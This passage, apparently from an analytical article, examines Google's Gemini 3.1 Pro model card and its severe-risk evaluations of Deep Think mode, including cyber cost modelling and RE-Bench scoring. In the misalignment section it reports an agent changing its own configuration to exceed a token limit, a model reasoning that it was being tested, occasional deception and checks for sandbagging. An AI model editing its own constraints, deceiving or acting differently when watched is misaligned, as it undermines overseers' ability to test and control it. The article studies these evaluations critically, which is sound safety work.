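That is an interpretation of the statute. Nobody appears to have publicly alleged that the Deep Think release broke SB 53, and no court or authority appears to have ruled on it. Calvin does not mention the law in the post that thezvi quotes.

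## What the Gemini 3.1 Pro card says about Deep Think

The card that Google published on 19 February 2026 is nine pages long. For most topics, such as training data and known limitations, Google refers readers to the older Gemini 3 Pro card. The last two pages contain a table of severe-risk results, each labeled as a test of "3.1 Pro" or of "Deep Think mode". This table is the most complete safety record for the February version of Deep Think. For the December version, Google had published one sentence on severe risks.

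### Which tests used the mode

| Risk domain | Setting tested | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Deep Think on | Below the alert threshold; no score |
| Cyber | Deep Think off and on | Above the alert threshold, below the CCL; no score |
| Harmful manipulation | Deep Think on | Below the alert threshold; maximum odds ratio 3.6 |
| Machine learning research and development | Deep Think on | Below the alert threshold; RE-Bench average 1.27 |
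| Misalignment | Deep Think on | Below the alert threshold; almost 100% success on three challenges |

In November, Google had described Gemini 3 Pro's CBRN answers as "accurate and occasionally actionable". It described Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers with Deep Think on as "highly accurate and actionable", but still judged that they were not novel, complete or detailed enough at critical stages to significantly help actors with low to medium resources. The wording suggests that the model had moved closer to the CCL, but readers can't tell how close it came, or whether the new base model or Deep Think was responsible. More detail would have been useful, since Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached a CBRN alert threshold.

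In the manipulation evaluation, the maximum odds ratio for changing people's beliefs, compared with a non-AI baseline, was the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. thezvi's objection to the November figures applies again, because Google does not say how many people changed their minds in the baseline group. Google also does not report the number of participants or any result for behaviour, such as donating money.

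The misalignment tests showed a clearer change. The model performed about as well as Gemini 3 Pro on stealth, but on situational awareness it succeeded almost every time at three challenges that no earlier model could solve consistently. One of them, "max tokens", requires the agent to write more text than a setting allows at once. The agent has to notice the limit and change its own configuration, according to Google DeepMind's November report. The new model's results on the other challenges were inconsistent, so Google placed it below the alert threshold. Google did not publish a new total to compare with the 3 of 11 challenges that Gemini 3 Pro had solved.

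In November, Google's experts thought Gemini 3 Pro's occasional deception was very unlikely to cause severe harm, because the model was poor at both stealth and situational awareness. The gain in situational awareness weakens the second reason, though Deep Think on Gemini 3.1 Pro is still poor at stealth. Google does not say in the card whether anyone repeated the deception tests.

### Why cost counts in the cyber test

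Google published a comparison with Deep Think on and off only for cyber risk. Without Deep Think, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had already passed the alert threshold, but the new model still did not reach the CCL. The increase fits the model's general progress, including a rise from 56.9% to 68.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, reported in the web version of the card. That benchmark tests how well an agent writes code and runs commands in a terminal. But Google gives no cyber scores, so readers can't tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro completed any of the 13 multi-stage attacks that Gemini 3 Pro had failed to complete.

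The model did "considerably worse" with Deep Think than without it once Google accounted for inference costs. Even with large amounts of inference compute, the results did not suggest that Deep Think made the model more capable.

Google includes cost in its cyber safety tests because of how it defines the risk. Google DeepMind says it uses the tests to estimate how much a model would reduce the cost of a high-impact attack. To develop this approach, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years. Experts estimated what each phase had cost, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions, and how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate. A model that succeeds more often but costs much more to run may save an attacker less money.

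A mode like Deep Think can make each attempt more likely to succeed and still produce fewer successes per dollar. As an invented example, suppose an attempt costs $1 and succeeds 10% of the time without Deep Think, but costs $10 and succeeds 40% of the time with it. The expected cost of one success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, or $10 without Deep Think and $25 with it. For $10, an attacker could make ten attempts without Deep Think, with a 65% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or one attempt with it, with a 40% chance of success.

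Cost would matter much less to a state with a large budget and a valuable target. It would also matter less to an attacker who gets only one try because a failed intrusion can alert the defenders. In the example, that attacker would choose Deep Think. AI Ultra subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so an extra answer within their usage limits costs them nothing, though Google pays for the computation. If the ordinary model can't do a task at all, a low price per attempt doesn't help.

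Google's finding at high levels of inference compute addresses some of these worries. If a large compute budget added no capability, a rich attacker would gain little from the mode. The finding less clearly applies to an attacker who has only one try. Under the November method, Google counted a challenge as solved if any of many attempts succeeded, so its results are weak evidence of the chance of success on the first. Google also doesn't specify how much compute it used.

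The lack of a gain is a little surprising, because Deep Think helps with other hard problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam without it and 48.4% with it. Google offers no explanation, but longer reasoning may help less in cyber challenges because the agent has to learn about a system by acting on it.

Still, this is the best evidence in Google's favour, because it is the only published severe-risk result that separates Deep Think from the underlying model. thezvi writes that, according to Google's reports, Deep Think looks no more dangerous than the 3.1 baseline once its added cost is taken into account. Google made that comparison only for cyber risk, so the result should not be extended to other risks.

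The cyber result also raises doubt about the rest of the table. Testing only with Deep Think on makes sense if that is the model's most capable mode, because a pass then also covers the ordinary model. But if Deep Think can do worse than the ordinary model at equal cost, it might also do worse under a time limit, and the tests of machine learning research could have underestimated what Gemini 3.1 Pro can do without it.

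### RE-Bench and the doubled score

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues published in 2024, consists of seven machine learning research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. In November, Google DeepMind left out two tasks that require internet access. For each of the other five, it modelled an agent that had 32 hours, split into 16 two-hour attempts. Google ran each task 24 times, repeatedly drew samples of 16 runs and took the best score in each sample. Because the agent can't see its score in one of the tasks, and so couldn't pick out its best attempt, Google averaged the scores for that task.

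RE-Bench normalises each score as (s − s₀)/(s₁ − s₀), where s is the agent's result, s₀ is the starting solution's result and s₁ is the result of a human-written reference solution. An agent that makes no improvement gets 0, and one that matches the reference solution gets 1.

Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think on averaged 1.27, a gain of 0.23. Google published no score for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think off, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from the new model and how much from Deep Think.

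In the February card, Google refers readers to the November report for the method instead of restating it. This suggests that the method was the same but doesn't confirm it. If the two-hour limit applied, it may have limited Deep Think's performance. At five minutes per answer, for example, an agent would have time for only 24 answers in each attempt.

Google singles out one task, Optimise LLM Foundry, in which the agent has to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it does. The model reduced the running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. Google DeepMind describes this as double the "human-normalised baseline score". The model's script was indeed twice as fast as the human one (94/47 = 2), but its normalised score was not 2:

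- **Measured in seconds**, the score is (300 − 47)/(300 − 94) = 1.23. A score of 2 would be impossible, because it would require a negative running time.
- **Measured by the logarithm of the running time**, which RE-Bench uses for this task, it is ln(300/47)/ln(300/94) = 1.60. A score of 2 would require a running time of about 29 seconds.

So "double" describes the speed. This is probably just loose wording. If Google had mistakenly used 2 instead of 1.60 in its five-task average, the correct average would be 1.19, still well above Gemini 3 Pro's.

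An average of 1.27 doesn't mean that the model is a better researcher than a human expert, because the tasks are short and well defined, and most of the scores come from the best of 16 attempts. Google says RE-Bench covers a narrow part of what AI researchers do. In November, it argued that a model was unlikely to accelerate AI progress meaningfully "so long as performance on this benchmark remains low". That was reasonable, because a model that fails at small research tasks will probably fail at large ones. The benchmark gives much less reassurance about a model that beats the human solutions on average.

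Google's conclusion now depends more on where it set the alert threshold, which it hasn't published. If the threshold is a RE-Bench average, it must be above 1.27. Google called Gemini 3 Pro's score "substantially below" the threshold in November, but in February it wrote only that the new score "remains beneath" it.

### What Google left out

Google gives no numerical alert threshold for any domain, so readers cannot check whether a result falls below one. It also doesn't give the inference budget for any test with Deep Think on, although the mode's results may depend heavily on that budget. It dates the results only "as of February, 2026", so it may have finished every test before it released the upgrade on 12 February, or run some during the following week. The missing dates are a serious omission because critics had complained about that week.

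The card names no outside testers and describes no outside results. The November report has a section on independent testing for each domain, but does not name the testers. It also covers checks for sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. Google found no sandbagging in Gemini 3 Pro, but it found transcripts in which the model seemed to know it was in an artificial environment. In an easier version of the "max tokens" challenge, for instance, the model reasoned that it was probably being tested on changing its own constraints. The February version is better at situational awareness, so the same checks would be more important for it, but the card does not report them.

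Google also publishes no content-safety result for Deep Think. Its figures compare Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, and none is labeled as a Deep Think result. Violations of its safety policies rose by 0.10% on text prompts and 0.11% across languages, and fell by 0.33% on images. Google's reviewers judged that the regressions were overwhelmingly false positives or not egregious. Google documented more for the December version, publishing a sentence on content safety with the mode on.

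Google refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro FSF report for more details, but that report is dated November 2025 and contains nothing about Gemini 3.1 Pro. No revised edition seems to have appeared, and the web version of the card still linked to the same report in June 2026. In late July, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still had no FSF report for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

thezvi thought the summary was "way better than nothing" but still "rather unacceptable". He considered Gemini 3.1 Pro a true candidate for a frontier model and thought that publishing only quick summaries for such a model set a very poor precedent. He also made a mistake that makes the results look worse than they are, writing that the model had reached several alert thresholds that Gemini 3 Pro had already reached. Google names only one, for cyber, and states that the model remained below the others.

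Google had explained this kind of brevity a year earlier. When critics called the Gemini 2.5 Pro card meagre, a spokesperson told Fortune that Google would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Under that policy, the Gemini 3 Pro report could serve for the whole Gemini 3 series. An AI governance expert objected at the time that later variants of a model can behave very differently from the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro illustrates the problem, since Google released it mainly because it could do things its predecessor couldn't. thezvi's criticism is fair, because Google had already done the tests and had shown in November that it could describe such tests in 25 pages without waiting for a new model family.

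### What version 3.1 of the framework changed

Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, still doesn't commit Google to publishing results for each model. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomes the update overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Google doesn't explain when it would involve outside experts or what information they would receive. The GovAI author suggests that Google publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, as Anthropic has committed to do.

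On re-testing, Google DeepMind now describes a separate check for material changes in capability. It runs the check after a post-training run, the later stage of training that refines a model's abilities and behaviour. The check compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment. This would probably catch another change like the one from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it could miss a new Deep Think that only uses more computation with the same model, because that involves no training run. The framework now mentions inference compute, but this helps only once Google has decided to run the tests.

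Google may also skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if an internal body accepts the risk. This exception might cover selected API users, but it would not cover a release to everyone who pays for AI Ultra.

The update also changes the consequences of a high score on situational awareness. Google has turned the first misalignment CCL, almost word for word, into a tracked capability level (TCL), a new category for significant but not severe harm. A model at a TCL needs a risk assessment and, if the risk is too high, safeguards. It does not need the safety case that a CCL requires, and Google defines alert thresholds only for CCLs. The new rule is stricter in one respect, because the old level was exploratory and had no formal criteria for accepting the risk. The GovAI author calls the new level arguably the most important TCL to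 get right, but finds its definition vague and can't tell which tests would show that a model had reached it.

### Later cards

Google has since used the February evaluation to support its safety claims about other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), published in May, argues that the new model has no material increase in severe-risk capabilities over Gemini 3.1 Pro and is therefore also unlikely to reach a CCL. The card reports additional tests for cyber risk but doesn't mention Deep Think. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026), published in June, bases its assessment of a speech translation model on the evaluation of "Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think mode", then Google's most generally capable model.

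This is a reasonable way to avoid repeating expensive tests, especially for a translation tool. But more products then depend on a table with few numbers. If the February tests missed something, the mistake could carry over into the later cards.

In the August version of the audio card, Google DeepMind (2026) adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached no TCL either. Google introduced TCLs two months after it published the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, so it must have either run new tests or compared its old results with the new levels. It doesn't appear to have published that work. In November 2026, Google DeepMind still listed the Gemini 3.1 Pro card as last updated on 19 February.

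Deep Think has had no card of its own since version 2.5, so any safety results Google has published for later versions are probably in the cards for their base models. The most recent flagship model card on Google's list, dated 13 October 2026, is for Gemini 4 Argon.
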